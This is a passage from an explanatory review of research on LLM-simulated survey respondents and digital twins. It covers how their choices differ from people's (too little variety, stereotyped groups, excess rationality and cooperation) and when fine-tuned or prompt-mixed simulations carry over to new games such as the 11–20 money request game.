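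On new studies, fine-tuning made predictions of individuals slightly worse. Qwen's accuracy, with partial credit for near misses, fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. Making the spread of answers more realistic often lowers individual accuracy. With a different training method, Kolluri and colleagues showed the model two people's answers to the same question and rewarded it for preferring the one that the described person gave. Accuracy rose to 74.0%, but the distance between distributions improved only to 0.181. For generating training data, a realistic spread probably matters more than a few points of accuracy.

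### New features, new products and new customers

In *Using LLMs for Market Research*, Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025) tested how far fine-tuning carries over from one product to another. They studied willingness to pay, the most a customer would pay for a feature. In each of five surveys, they showed about 300 people 12 pairs of products with different features and prices, and asked which they preferred and whether they would buy it. A statistical model uses these choices to estimate how much value each feature adds and how much each extra dollar of price subtracts. Dividing the first by the second gives willingness to pay. In an early test with an older GPT model, fluoride added 1.647 units of value to toothpaste and each dollar subtracted 0.484, so the simulated customers would pay 1.647/0.484 = $3.40 for fluoride. An earlier human study had found $3.27.

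The estimates matched less closely in the main surveys. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers implied a value of $8.20 for fluoride, compared with $2.60 from people's answers. For a projector built into a laptop, the implied value was almost three times the human one. The model's answers also implied that customers would like pancake-flavoured toothpaste, but they did not. In October 2025, Brand and colleagues still described the simulated estimates in their abstract as "realistic and comparable" to human ones. In the version they revised in April 2026, they describe the estimates as "often inaccurate and in some cases wrong-signed".

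The researchers then turned each survey's roughly 3,600 human choices into training examples. After fine-tuning on choices between ordinary toothpastes, GPT's answers about the new flavours were closer to people's. Fine-tuning on ordinary laptops likewise improved its answers about the projector. But fine-tuning on laptops didn't improve its answers about tablets, even though the two surveys covered similar features, such as storage and memory. What people will pay for extra storage in a $1,200 laptop may be a poor predictor of what they will pay for it in a $550 tablet.

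Fine-tuning also failed to reproduce differences between customer segments, such as richer and poorer buyers. One likely reason is that the training examples, as Brand and colleagues describe them, contain the shopping situation, the products and the choice, but nothing about the customer, so a model can't learn from them how segments differ. The Marketing Science Institute's summary, *How Well Do LLMs Predict WTP?*, suggests that each group may need its own model. Kolluri and colleagues included demographic profiles and found that fine-tuning brought predictions closer to human answers by an average of 28.5% across demographic categories, but reduced the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups by only 10.6%.

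*Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026), by researchers at Stanford, reports predictions of how much people would have to be paid to give up digital and traditional goods, known as their willingness to accept. Adding rich information about each person, beyond demographics, made the predictions significantly more accurate. Fine-tuning improved them further, as did retrieval, in which the program looks up relevant records and adds them to the prompt. Changing the temperature or the style of prompt made little difference. Accuracy still varied between goods and between demographic groups, so a company couldn't use a good average result to judge whether to trust the prediction for a particular product or group.

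### Which human data to collect

A phone company that wants to fine-tune a generator should start with renewal decisions by its own customers. Fine-tuning on records of a different product, or of customers in another country, may work no better than a well-written prompt. The company would need some local data to find out.

Testing more varied offers probably helps more than giving the same offers to more customers. In SocSci210, the benefit of adding participants levelled off at about 10% of each study's sample, or roughly 190 people in a typical study. That result came from training on 170 studies at once, but the hotel game's generator also improved greatly with data from only 110 people. In a trial of 2,000 customers, the company would likely learn more from testing ten discounts than from testing two.

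Each record should include what the company knows about the customer and all of their offers and decisions in order. The company should keep some customers and at least one discount level out of training entirely. It can then have the model generate complete histories for similar customers and check whether these simulated customers switch, leave and return as often as the real ones.

The records should also contain actual decisions rather than survey answers like those Brand and colleagues collected. If customers say they would refuse a price rise but then pay it, fine-tuning on their answers will make the model more confident in the wrong prediction.

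## How simulated behaviour differs from human behaviour

Simulated participants tend to differ from humans in the same ways across studies. Their answers vary too little, they caricature social groups, and as customers they are more logical and patient than real ones. Some of these differences only distort a choice predictor's probabilities, while others also reduce its accuracy by teaching it a wrong rule.

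### Too little variety

In an early study, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT a range of personas. Its average answers matched those of a human survey, but its individual answers varied less than people's did.

Richer personas have not solved the problem. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether surveys of digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly. They made some answers look nearly universal, according to the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*.

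Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, measured the missing variety in 19 new studies, on topics from luxury goods to privacy. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 survey back to take part and put the same questions to each person's digital twin. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article. The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's on 154 of them.

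The likely cause is that a persona moves the model only part of the way from its default answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by an average of 0.175 from the model's answers with no persona, and by 0.252 from those of the people they represented. So even with a person's answers to 500 questions in the prompt, the twin stayed closer to the generic model than to the person. (Some of the 0.252 comes from people's own inconsistency, which no twin could match.)

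To see how low variety makes a predictor overconfident, suppose each of the phone company's customers has a minimum discount and accepts any offer that reaches it. Among real customers, the minimums average 15%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The simulated customers' minimums also average 15%, but they are more alike. If the minimums follow a bell curve, these are the shares of customers who accept:

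| Discount offered | Real customers (standard deviation 10 points) | Simulated customers (7 points) | Simulated customers (3 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 8% | under 1% |
| 10% | 31% | 24% | 5% |
| 15% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 69% | 76% | 95% |
| 25% | 84% | 92% | over 99% |

A predictor trained on either simulation would lose no accuracy, but its probabilities would be too extreme at every discount except 15%. The exaggeration is fairly mild when the simulated spread is 70% of the human one, the ratio Park and colleagues found for the survey answers of demographic twins. With the narrowest spread, the company would expect 95% of customers to accept 20% off, but only 69% would. It would also expect raising the discount to 25% to gain about 5 percentage points, when the true gain is 15.

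In the hotel game, low variety may be one reason why predictors trained on simulated players had poor calibration.

### Caricatured groups

Smith and colleagues also found that digital twins exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. That seems to contradict the finding that simulated answers are too alike, but the two are compatible because variation has two parts:

total variance = variance between the group averages + average variance within the groups.

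Suppose two groups of equal size rate a price from 1 to 5. Among real people, the groups average 2.9 and 3.1, with a standard deviation of 1.4 within each. The variance is 0.01 between groups and 1.96 within them, so group membership accounts for about 0.5% of the total. Among simulated people, the groups average 2.5 and 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each. The variance between groups and the variance within them are both 0.25, so the total falls from 1.97 to 0.50 and group membership accounts for half of it. A predictor trained on the simulated ratings would rely heavily on group membership, which is almost no help in predicting real people's ratings.

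Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that language models are likely to misportray groups and to "flatten" them, which means losing the variety within each group. They found both problems in four models, using studies with 3,200 participants across 16 demographic identities. They also warn that a prompt such as "You are a Black woman" can essentialise an identity, which means treating it as what determines how someone thinks.

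Training text probably contributes to this. People mention their religion or ethnicity when it is relevant to what they are saying, and rarely when they write about something like phone contracts. The words "as a Catholic" therefore appear mostly before opinions related to being Catholic. Text that outsiders write about a group also adds their stereotypes of it.

The errors don't all go in one direction, however. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models' answers with those of real groups in ten American and Canadian surveys, on seven topics including health, crime and employment. The models exaggerated the differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. On some questions about lived experience, such as access to services, the differences disappeared. Different models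 sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports compression in a twin system called THESEUS, which pulled every group towards an even split. As a result, it was off by 13.8 percentage points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, compared with 6.6 for the whole sample. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, but Ratto's findings make it plausible. They also rule out a simple correction, because halving every simulated group difference would improve the results on some topics and worsen them on others.

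Ratto's most damaging result is that the models' answers for each group were less accurate than assigning every group the survey's average answer. The comparison is a little unfair to simulation, because a company with no human data doesn't have that average. But a company that has even a rough average from real customers should be wary of letting a language model adjust it for age or income.

Simulations are less accurate for some groups than for others. Ratto found larger errors for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for richer and better-educated people, and for those with moderate political views. In Smith and colleagues' surveys, the errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults. Pew Research Center also noted, in an earlier summary of the research,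 that AI estimates represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones.

A predictor that learns a stereotype about a group will make systematic errors about individuals in it. Suppose the phone company plans to offer renewals through its app. Customers who already use the app accept 75% of the time and other customers 15% of the time, whatever their age. Half of the customers over 65 use the app, compared with 80% of younger customers. Overall, 45% of older customers and 63% of younger customers therefore accept. Each simulated customer's persona includes both age and app use, but the language model relies on a stereotype about age. In the simulation, 10% of older customers and 90% of younger customers accept, whether or not they use the app.

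| Customer | Real acceptance | Predictor trained on the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 65, uses the app | 75% | 10% |
| Over 65, doesn't use it | 15% | 10% |
| Younger, uses the app | 75% | 90% |
| Younger, doesn't use it | 15% | 90% |

The predictor makes the same mistake about every older app user. Of 1,000 older customers, 500 use the app and 375 of those would accept the offer, but a company that sent it only to customers the predictor expected to accept would reach none of them. The predictor would be correct for 55% of older customers and 63% of younger ones. A predictor that had learned to take app use into account would be correct for 80% of older customers and 77% of younger ones.

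Correcting the group averages wouldn't be enough. If the company raised its forecasts for older customers to their actual acceptance rate of 45%, the forecast would be 30 percentage points too low for those who use the app and 30 points too high for those who don't.

Peng and colleagues suspect that something similar happens with their twins. The answers of twins given the full persona differed by only 0.132 from those of twins given only demographic facts. They differed more from the answers generated with no persona and from the people's own answers. This evidence is only suggestive, because both kinds of twin run on the same model and the full persona includes the demographic facts.

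### Weak prediction of individuals

Peng and colleagues ran 19 studies with 1,784 people, many of whom took part in several. They compared full twins with three simpler alternatives: a twin given only 14 demographic facts about the person, one with an empty persona, and a random draw from the answer scale. Accuracy here gives partial credit for near misses, as in the original Twin-2K-500 tests. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins who also gave higher answers than other twins.

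| What the model had about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

(The empty persona has a correlation above zero because people in some studies saw different versions of a question.)

The full persona raised accuracy by 0.014 over no persona, and its small lead over demographic facts alone could be due to chance. The correlation rose more clearly, but at 0.2 it was still weak. At that level, if answers follow a bell curve, the phone company could use twins to guess which of two customers was keener on an offer and be right about 56% of the time, compared with about 55% using demographic facts alone.

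The correlation can improve while accuracy hardly changes. Suppose one customer needs a 10% discount and another needs 20%. Their demographic twins might both need 15%, which is wrong by 5 points for each customer. Their full twins might need 15% and 25%, which is wrong by the same amount but correctly shows that the second customer is harder to persuade. The full twins would therefore help a company decide whom to call first, but not how large a discount to offer.

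The twins' averages weren't reliable either. On a typical outcome, they differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues estimate that asking just ten people would give an error of about the same size.

These results look much worse than those of Park and colleagues, whose interviews closed half of the gap between the accuracy of predicting a common answer for everyone and the consistency with which people repeat their own answers. This is partly because the studies asked different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues mostly tested attitudes, many of which people had revealed in their interviews. Peng and colleagues tested new experiments and unfamiliar material, where knowing someone's personality scores may not help much in predicting what they will do. A company with a new offer is in a position closer to the second case.

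The two groups also calculate correlation differently. As Peng and colleagues point out, Park and colleagues correlate answers across questions for each person, whereas Peng and colleagues correlate them across people for each question. The first method gives higher figures because preferences that most people share raise the correlation. If nearly everybody likes weekends and dislikes tax forms, a twin that gives those answers will correlate well with anyone. Predicting which customers will renew requires the second kind of correlation.

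Correlations were higher for cognitive questions, questions about how people interact with technology, and topics such as conflict and personality. They were lower for politics and on questions where people might want to give a respectable answer.

### Too much rationality

Economists identify the rational choice between two gambles by comparing their expected values, the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of $12 has an expected value of $6, so it is the rational choice over a certain $5, but many people would take the $5.

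Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, compared language models with people on the gambles that Bourgin and colleagues had used to train their networks. They kept the 9,831 problems, out of more than 13,000, that gave people full probabilities and feedback. They asked models from 2024 to predict what a participant would choose and, separately, to choose as if they were participants. The models answered at once in one version and reasoned step by step first in another.

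With reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always picking the higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's choices. Both the choices and the rule appear to be yes-or-no variables. If so, the published errors imply that GPT-4o predicted the higher-value gamble in about 97% of problems, while a majority of people chose it in about 74%. When GPT-4o played the participant instead of predicting one, it was nearly as rational, with a correlation of 0.90. Giving the decision-maker a demographic profile made little difference.

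A predictor that learned the expected-value rule from simulated choices would contradict the human majority in about a quarter of problems. The simulation would also be overconfident. In a trial on 1,000 problems, a model that reasoned before answering gave the same answer each time it saw a given problem, even when its sampling included some randomness. If 60% of people pick a gamble and the model always picks it, the squared error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, which happens to equal the average error of the best reasoning models. A small network trained on a psychological theory and about a hundred of these problems had reached an error of 0.016.

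GPT-4 Turbo still didn't behave like people when it was stopped from reasoning. Its predictions correlated with people's choices about as well as they did with reasoning (0.60, against 0.64), but the model seemed to weigh the probabilities sensibly at some times and ignore them at others.

Liu and colleagues suggest that simulated choices are too rational because authors and editors remove mistakes and faulty logic from books and articles before models are trained on them. People also overestimate how rational others are. In a further test, participants and models inferred what someone liked from what that person had chosen. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ones, because both relied on the assumption that the person had chosen rationally. A researcher who reads simulated choices to check whether they "look human" is therefore likely to approve of choices that are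 too rational.

Peng and colleagues found the same tendency in newer twins, which showed more knowledge of marketplace fees than their human counterparts and picked answers that reflected better quantitative intuition. The twins also failed to show the compromise effect, in which adding an extreme option makes the middle one more popular. They showed a strong default effect, a preference for whatever option is already selected, in a famous experiment, but the effect disappeared in a new one. In the famous experiment, the twins were probably repeating what psychologists had published about people.

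Language models are easily swayed by context that shouldn't affect a purely rational choice, so "too rational" doesn't fully describe how they differ from people. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a choice between standard and premium versions of products such as jam or a chef's knife. The prompts framed the purchase as either a treat or routine. All 12 models picked the premium version more often when it was a treat, and the average model did so more than twice as often. People also choose premium versions more often when the purchase is a treat.

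The theory that Sun and colleagues tested explains why people do this. A shopper values a product at

α_Q × quality − α_P × price,

where α_Q and α_P are the attention given to quality and price. Suppose the fancy jam is 20 points better on a quality scale and costs $3 more. The shopper buys it if 20 × α_Q is greater than 3 × α_P. In the theory, thinking of the jam as a treat draws attention to quality and away from price, so α_Q rises relative to α_P.

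Sun and colleagues then varied prices and quality slightly to estimate how strongly each model responded to them. They combined ten models with five kinds of context, such as paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account. In only 26% of combinations did the treat framing make a model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. In 12% it did the opposite on both, and in the rest it produced only one of the two shifts. All the models preferred lower prices and higher quality in every context, so they weren't choosing at random.

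No people took part, so the human side of this comparison rests on theory and earlier experiments. These suggest that people care less about a dollar off when they are treating themselves, whereas many of the simulated shoppers respond to a discount just as much as they otherwise would, or more. If that is right, a predictor trained on simulated shoppers could correctly learn that people are more likely to choose premium jam as a treat, but overestimate how much a discount would influence them.

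### Too much cooperation

Developers of customer-service agents often test them on simulated customers. In one such test, τ-bench, a language model plays an airline passenger or online shopper who wants, for example, to change a flight or return a parcel. An AI agent tries to help while following the company's rules. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the test's 165 tasks with 451 people playing the customer and compared them with 31 simulators dealing with the same agent.

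The agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with human ones because the simulated customers made its work too easy. They gave all their details at the start, showed little uncertainty and, when the agent made a mistake, tried another way instead of objecting. Real people supplied information in pieces and got frustrated.

Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compared success rates with simulated and human customers at each level. The average gap was 17 percentage points with GPT-5.1 as the customer and 10 with GPT-4o, only slightly more than the 8 points between separate groups of people. GPT-4o was nevertheless among the least realistic in its way of speaking, including politeness and length, so a simulated customer can apparently produce roughly the right outcomes without sounding like a real one.

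People scored 92.7 out of 100 on a combined measure of realism when compared with other people, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The measure covers both behaviour and ratings of the service, and the simulators' ratings were too generous. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% and its overall quality by 18% of the rating scale.

The human customers were paid volunteers acting out a problem they didn't have. Someone who has really missed a flight would probably be less patient, so the gap between simulated and actual customers may be larger than Zhou and colleagues measured.

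Post-training is a likely cause, since developers reward chat models for being clear, polite and helpful, and playing a customer calls for less of all three. The same training may explain some of the opinions that Peng and colleagues recorded. Their twins were more likely than the people they simulated to believe that others are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and found targeted advertising less intrusive. A phone company that asked twins about sharing customers' data would probably underestimate how much customers object.

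Simulated data poses the greatest risk to a choice predictor in situations where real people lose patience. Suppose a company simulates customers who have just received a wrong bill, and 10% of the simulated customers leave when 60% of real ones would. A predictor trained on this data will forecast "stay" for customers who are more likely to leave, so the company won't call them to try to keep them.

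### Attempts at repair

Simulated answers vary too little. Raising the temperature can increase the variation, but added randomness can't make the differences between simulated people match those between the real ones. When Peng and colleagues varied the temperature for their twins, 0 gave the best results, raising the average correlation from 0.197 to 0.232.

That is good enough for some purposes. In the discount example, a researcher could add random noise with a standard deviation of about 9.5 points to every simulated minimum, which would give the narrowest simulation the true spread of 10 (because 3² + 9.5² ≈ 10²). The predictor would then output the right probability for each discount. But the researcher would first need data from real customers to measure the true spread.

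Using a better model doesn't reliably make simulated behaviour more realistic. Peng and colleagues got better overall results with GPT-4.1 than with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable GPT models simulated customers more realistically, but that this didn't hold reliably for other model families. In Sun and colleagues' tests, neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning consistently made choices more human. Verasight reports that newer models, combinations of models and live news didn't improve THESEUS, and that going from 500 simulated respondents to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. Stronger models have come out since most of these tests and may do better, but nothing so far suggests that more capable models are automatically more realistic.

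How well fine-tuning works depends on how closely the new task resembles the recorded one, and the mixed results are consistent with this. A version of GPT-4.1 that Peng and colleagues fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 answers was no better overall on the new studies, and twins built on Centaur were worse than twins built on GPT. Zhou and colleagues tested four small models whose developers had fine-tuned them to simulate users or sound human. The four scored between 46.9 and 67.2 for realism, while Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of about the same size, scored 69.5.

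Peng and colleagues condensed each person's answers to about a tenth of their original length. For example, they replaced the questions in a personality test with the person's score and how it ranked against other people's. Twins given these shorter personas cost less to run and performed about as well as those given the full answers. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers were less rational, and closer to what people had chosen, when they asked it to predict the choices of monkeys instead of humans.

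## Whether simulated behaviour carries over to new games and studies

Simulated choices are most useful where nobody has collected human ones, such as for a renewal offer that the phone company has never made. But most of the successes so far come from settings where researchers already had human data and could adjust the prompt or the model until the simulation matched it. Two teams have tested whether such a match carries over to new games, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) found in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* that almost nothing made language models play a very simple game as people do. Manning and Horton (2026) started from the same game in *General Social Agents* and built simulated players that, on average, predicted human choices in new games better than standard economic theories did.

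### The 11–20 money request game

In a game that the economists Arad and Rubinstein published in 2012, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more. They designed the game to measure level-k reasoning. In this theory, a level-0 player acts naively, and each higher level plays the best reply to the level below. The naive choice in this game is 20, the largest sure payment.

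| Player | Expects the other to ask for | Asks for | Earns if right | Share of 108 students who asked for this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | – | 20 | 20 | 6% |
| Level 1 | 20 | 19 | 19 + 20 = 39 | 12% |
| Level 2 | 19 | 18 | 18 + 20 = 38 | 30% |
| Level 3 | 18 | 17 | 17 + 20 = 37 | 32% |

The undercutting can continue down to 11, but the best reply to 11 is 20 again, so no fixed pair of requests is stable. The game does have an equilibrium in probabilities, meaning a way of randomising from which neither player gains by deviating. On average, a player who asks for r earns

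r + 20 × (probability that the other player asks for r + 1).

Asking for 20 always earns 20, so in equilibrium every other request that players make must also earn 20 on average. For 19 to earn that, 5% of players must ask for 20. For 18 to earn it, 10% must ask for 19. The same calculation gives 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, which leaves 25% for 15. An equilibrium player therefore asks for 15 or 16 half of the time, but only 7% of the students did. The students' most common request, 17, was also the most profitable against other students. It earned an average of 17 + 20 × 0.30 = 23 shekels, compared with 20.2 for 19.

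### Eight models and one favourite answer

In early 2024, Gao and colleagues (a different team from the one that proposed the equivalent sample size) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta play the game in 1,000 separate sessions each, and compared the results with those of the 108 students. The more advanced models, apart from GPT-3.5, mostly asked for 19 or 20, two or three levels below the typical student. GPT-3.5's requests covered every level and varied more than the students' did. All eight distributions differed significantly from the human one, and bigger models were not reliably closer to it.

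Details of the prompt that shouldn't matter changed the models' answers. GPT-4 reasoned less deeply in Chinese than in English, while GPT-3.5 moved towards the middle levels of reasoning. Telling GPT-3.5 that it was a "rational" or a "human" player made its requests less varied and concentrated them at a depth that few people show.

Gao and colleagues then tried the usual ways of making models respond more like people. They recruited 143 Americans and put their demographic details into the prompts, but the requests became neither more varied nor more human. When they showed the models three worked examples, the models mostly copied them, so examples of 18 to 20 produced high requests and examples of 11 to 13 produced low ones. Giving two of the models the original 2012 paper brought their requests closer to the students', but the difference was still significant.

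Only fine-tuning GPT-4o produced a distribution that a statistical test couldn't distinguish from the students'. The model was trained on those same students' choices and stated reasons, so the result shows that GPT-4o can reproduce a distribution it has learned. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't evidence of how it would behave in new situations. They also tested Centaur, and its requests varied but were still unlike the students'.

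Arad and Rubinstein also ran a "costless" version, in which any request below 20 pays a flat 17, plus the bonus if it undercuts the other player by one. In the original results, which Manning and Horton reprint, requests for 17 fell from 32% to 9% in this version and requests for 19 rose from 12% to 40%. Gao and colleagues mistakenly report that people's choices barely changed, and they count it against GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet that theirs did. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are the models that failed this test, because their choices didn't change as people's did.

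Some of the models also got the rules wrong. Explanations from both Claude 3 models sometimes included the false claim that asking for one shekel more than the other player would earn the bonus. Current models are less likely to make that mistake, but getting the rules right wouldn't by itself make a model's choices vary across a thousand sessions the way different people's choices do.

### A mixture of reasoning levels

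Manning and Horton began with the same problem. Without special instructions, GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87% of 1,000 sessions. They reasoned that if people differ in how many steps ahead they think, the prompts should instruct the simulated players to think different numbers of steps ahead.

They wrote ten prompts. Most of them explained level-k reasoning and assigned a range of levels, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker." One asked for random low numbers, and one said only "You are Homo Economicus." GPT-4o played the game 100 times with each prompt, which gave a distribution of requests for each. A computer then searched for the mixture of prompts whose combined distribution came closest to that of the 108 students:

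share asking for r = w₁p₁(r) + w₂p₂(r) + … + w₁₀p₁₀(r),

where pᵢ(r) is how often prompt i led to request r, and the weights w add up to 1. The search gave 47% of the weight to the prompt for levels 1 to 3, 34% to one for levels 0 to 5, 11% to random low numbers, and nothing to *Homo economicus*.

The weights were chosen to fit the students' choices, so a good fit to those choices was expected. The next test applied the mixture, with the same weights, to two variants that the same economists had run with other students. One was the costless version. In the other, the "cycle" version, asking for 20 also earns the bonus if the other player asks for 11. The table shows the KL divergence between human and simulated requests, where zero is a perfect match.

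| Version of the game | GPT-4o without instructions | Fitted mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Original (used for fitting) | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Costless | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| Cycle | 0.95 | 0.28 |

Manning and Horton then created four games with smaller numbers. Three were copies of the originals with points from 1 to 10, and one had points from 1 to 7. They registered their plans and generated the simulated choices before collecting choices from 955 people recruited online. The mixture's error, again measured by KL divergence, was 53% to 73% lower than that of GPT-4o without instructions.

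The new players chose differently from the original students. In the 1–10 copy of the basic game, they most often chose 8, which corresponds to 18 in the original, where the students had favoured 17. In two of the three copies, the simulated players predicted the new players' choices better than the original students' results did. This is the most surprising of the four results, because a researcher would normally trust real data from nearly the same game over a simulation.

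### A random sample from 883,320 games

Because the researchers designed the four games, those games could still be unusually favourable. For a stricter test, Manning and Horton listed 883,320 games by varying the lowest and highest number allowed, the size of the bonus, the rule for earning it and the sure payment. In some games, both players earn the bonus by choosing different numbers, while in others they earn it only if both choose the lowest. The researchers drew 1,500 games at random and recruited 4,500 people to play one game each. After exclusions, they had 4,249 choices in 1,490 games, or about three per game. They used the same mixture of simulated players, built months earlier.

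Too few people played each game to compare distributions game by game, so Manning and Horton compared the probabilities each method had given to the choice a person then made. If the mixture gave that choice 20% and a rival method gave it 10%, the ratio is 2. They then took the geometric mean of these ratios.

| Rival method | Probability the mixture gave to people's choices, relative to the rival | Share of games where the mixture did better |
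|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without instructions | 1.54 times | 72% |
| Cognitive hierarchy model | 1.48 times | 64% |
| Equilibrium | 1.38 times | 62% |

In the cognitive hierarchy model, a relative of level-k, level-0 players choose at random and players at each higher level respond to a mixture of all the levels below.

These advantages look smaller beside a baseline that gives every option the same probability. The mixture typically gave the option a person chose only 1.22 times the baseline's probability, which in a game with ten options means about 12% instead of 10%. The other three methods therefore did worse than the baseline, by 11% to 21%. GPT-4o without instructions did worst, even though Manning and Horton had blended 20% random play into its predictions to make them less certain, as they had for the equilibrium and their own mixture.

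So the mixture's advantage over GPT-4o without instructions comes partly from being less overconfident. But the mixture also predicted choices better than equal probabilities, which contain no information about a game, so lower overconfidence doesn't explain the whole advantage. People chose the option the mixture rated most likely 24% of the time, in games with up to about 20 options.

The comparison with the cognitive hierarchy model is the least reliable. Manning and Horton did not preregister it and added it after readers suggested it. They set the model's one parameter, the average level of reasoning, to 1.5, a value from earlier research. Fitting it to the 108 students, as they did with their own weights, would have made the comparison fairer.

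Both authors disclose a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software they used for the simulations. Horton also advises Anthropic on economics. The registered plans and random choice of games limit how much a financial interest could have affected the main results.

### How both studies can be right

Gao and colleagues found that most advanced models asked for 19 or 20 by default, and Manning and Horton found the same in GPT-4o. The two teams also agree that demographic personas don't help, which makes sense in a game where age and income do little to predict how many steps ahead someone thinks.

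The two studies define success differently. Gao and colleagues asked whether simulated and human choices could have come from the same distribution, while Manning and Horton asked whether their simulated players predicted people better than the alternatives did. Even on the original game, the mixture of players that Manning and Horton count as a success would almost certainly fail Gao and colleagues' test. A common statistic for comparing a sample with a predicted distribution is twice the sample size times the KL divergence. For the 108 students and a divergence of 0.3, this is 2 × 108 × 0.3 ≈ 65. When there are ten possible requests, any value above about 17 is significant at the 5% level.

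The second test is usually the relevant one for training a choice predictor, which only has to beat whatever the company would otherwise use. But the company would have to begin, as Manning and Horton did, with a theory of why customers differ and some human choices to fit it to. It might write prompts for customers who renew out of habit, customers who compare every rival's price and customers who refuse the first offer on principle. It could then fit the mix of prompts to customers' responses to last year's discounts and test it on a different kind of offer, such as a free handset. Gao and colleagues' results are a reason not to skip those steps.

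### When the study is in the training text

A simulation can match a published experiment because the model's training data included descriptions of it. Gao and colleagues checked for this by asking each model, 100 times, to write out the instructions for two games: the 11–20 game and the much better-known beauty contest, in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The models reproduced the beauty contest's instructions correctly 75% to 100% of the time. For the 11–20 game, the best model was correct less than 3% of the time, and the others never were.

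Earlier studies had found that language models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest. In this game, a level-0 player guesses 50, a level-1 player 33 and a level-2 player 22, with guesses at higher levels approaching the equilibrium of zero. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites an experiment in which leading models guessed about 18 on average, compared with 37 for people. The models thus reasoned too deeply in the beauty contest but not deeply enough in the more obscure game. A researcher who assumed that a model's level in the beauty contest would carry over to the other game would have corrected its behaviour in the wrong direction.

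Asking a model for a game's instructions is a useful check that can raise suspicion of prior exposure, but it can't rule exposure out, because a model that can't recite the rules may still have been trained on a textbook's summary of the results. The 11–20 game is also less obscure than it was. The training data of models trained since 2024 may include Gao and colleagues' paper, which they expected to spoil the test eventually. Inventing a new game, as Manning and Horton did, is safer than trying to prove that a model hasn't seen an old one.

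Memory can also make simulated choices less human if the model remembers the textbook solution. Teo (2026) argues this in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, which collects 15 comparisons of models and people in strategic games. In Teo's account, a human choice is the textbook solution plus a deviation caused by people's limited ability to calculate, and a model playing a well-known game supplies only the solution. This account fits the beauty contest but not another result in the collection, in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in a one-round prisoner's dilemma and people cooperated 37% of the time. The textbook solution to that game is never to cooperate, so the model was further from it than people were. Post-training for agreeable behaviour seems a better explanation here.

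### When researchers tune the prompt until it fits

Manning and Horton also use an invented dictator game to illustrate how a prompt can match existing data but fail in a new game. One player divides $20 with another, and eight people in the dividing role give away $6, $6, $7, $7, $8, $8, $9 and $9. The prompt "You randomly choose numbers between 6 and 9" would match these offers very well, and "You are self-interested but fair" might too. If the sum to divide is $5, offers between $6 and $9 are impossible, but the second prompt can still produce sensible ones.

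The standard protection against overfitting is to tune on half of the data and test on the other half, but that wouldn't expose the bad prompt. Any four offers the researcher holds back will also lie between $6 and $9. A random split can show whether the prompt depends too much on which people happened to be in the first half, but not whether it depends on the $20, because both halves come from the same game, with the same stakes and instructions.

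Manning and Horton showed the same thing with real data by fitting a mixture of ten prompts of the form "You always pick 17", one for each number a player could request. The mixture matched the students' choices in the original 11–20 game perfectly, so it would have passed a test on any random split of that data. In the costless and cycle versions, it did worse than GPT-4o without instructions. They also tried prompts based on 20 historical figures, and the search put 89% of the weight on Julius Caesar. That mixture hardly improved the fit even in the original game, so its weakness was visible without testing other versions.

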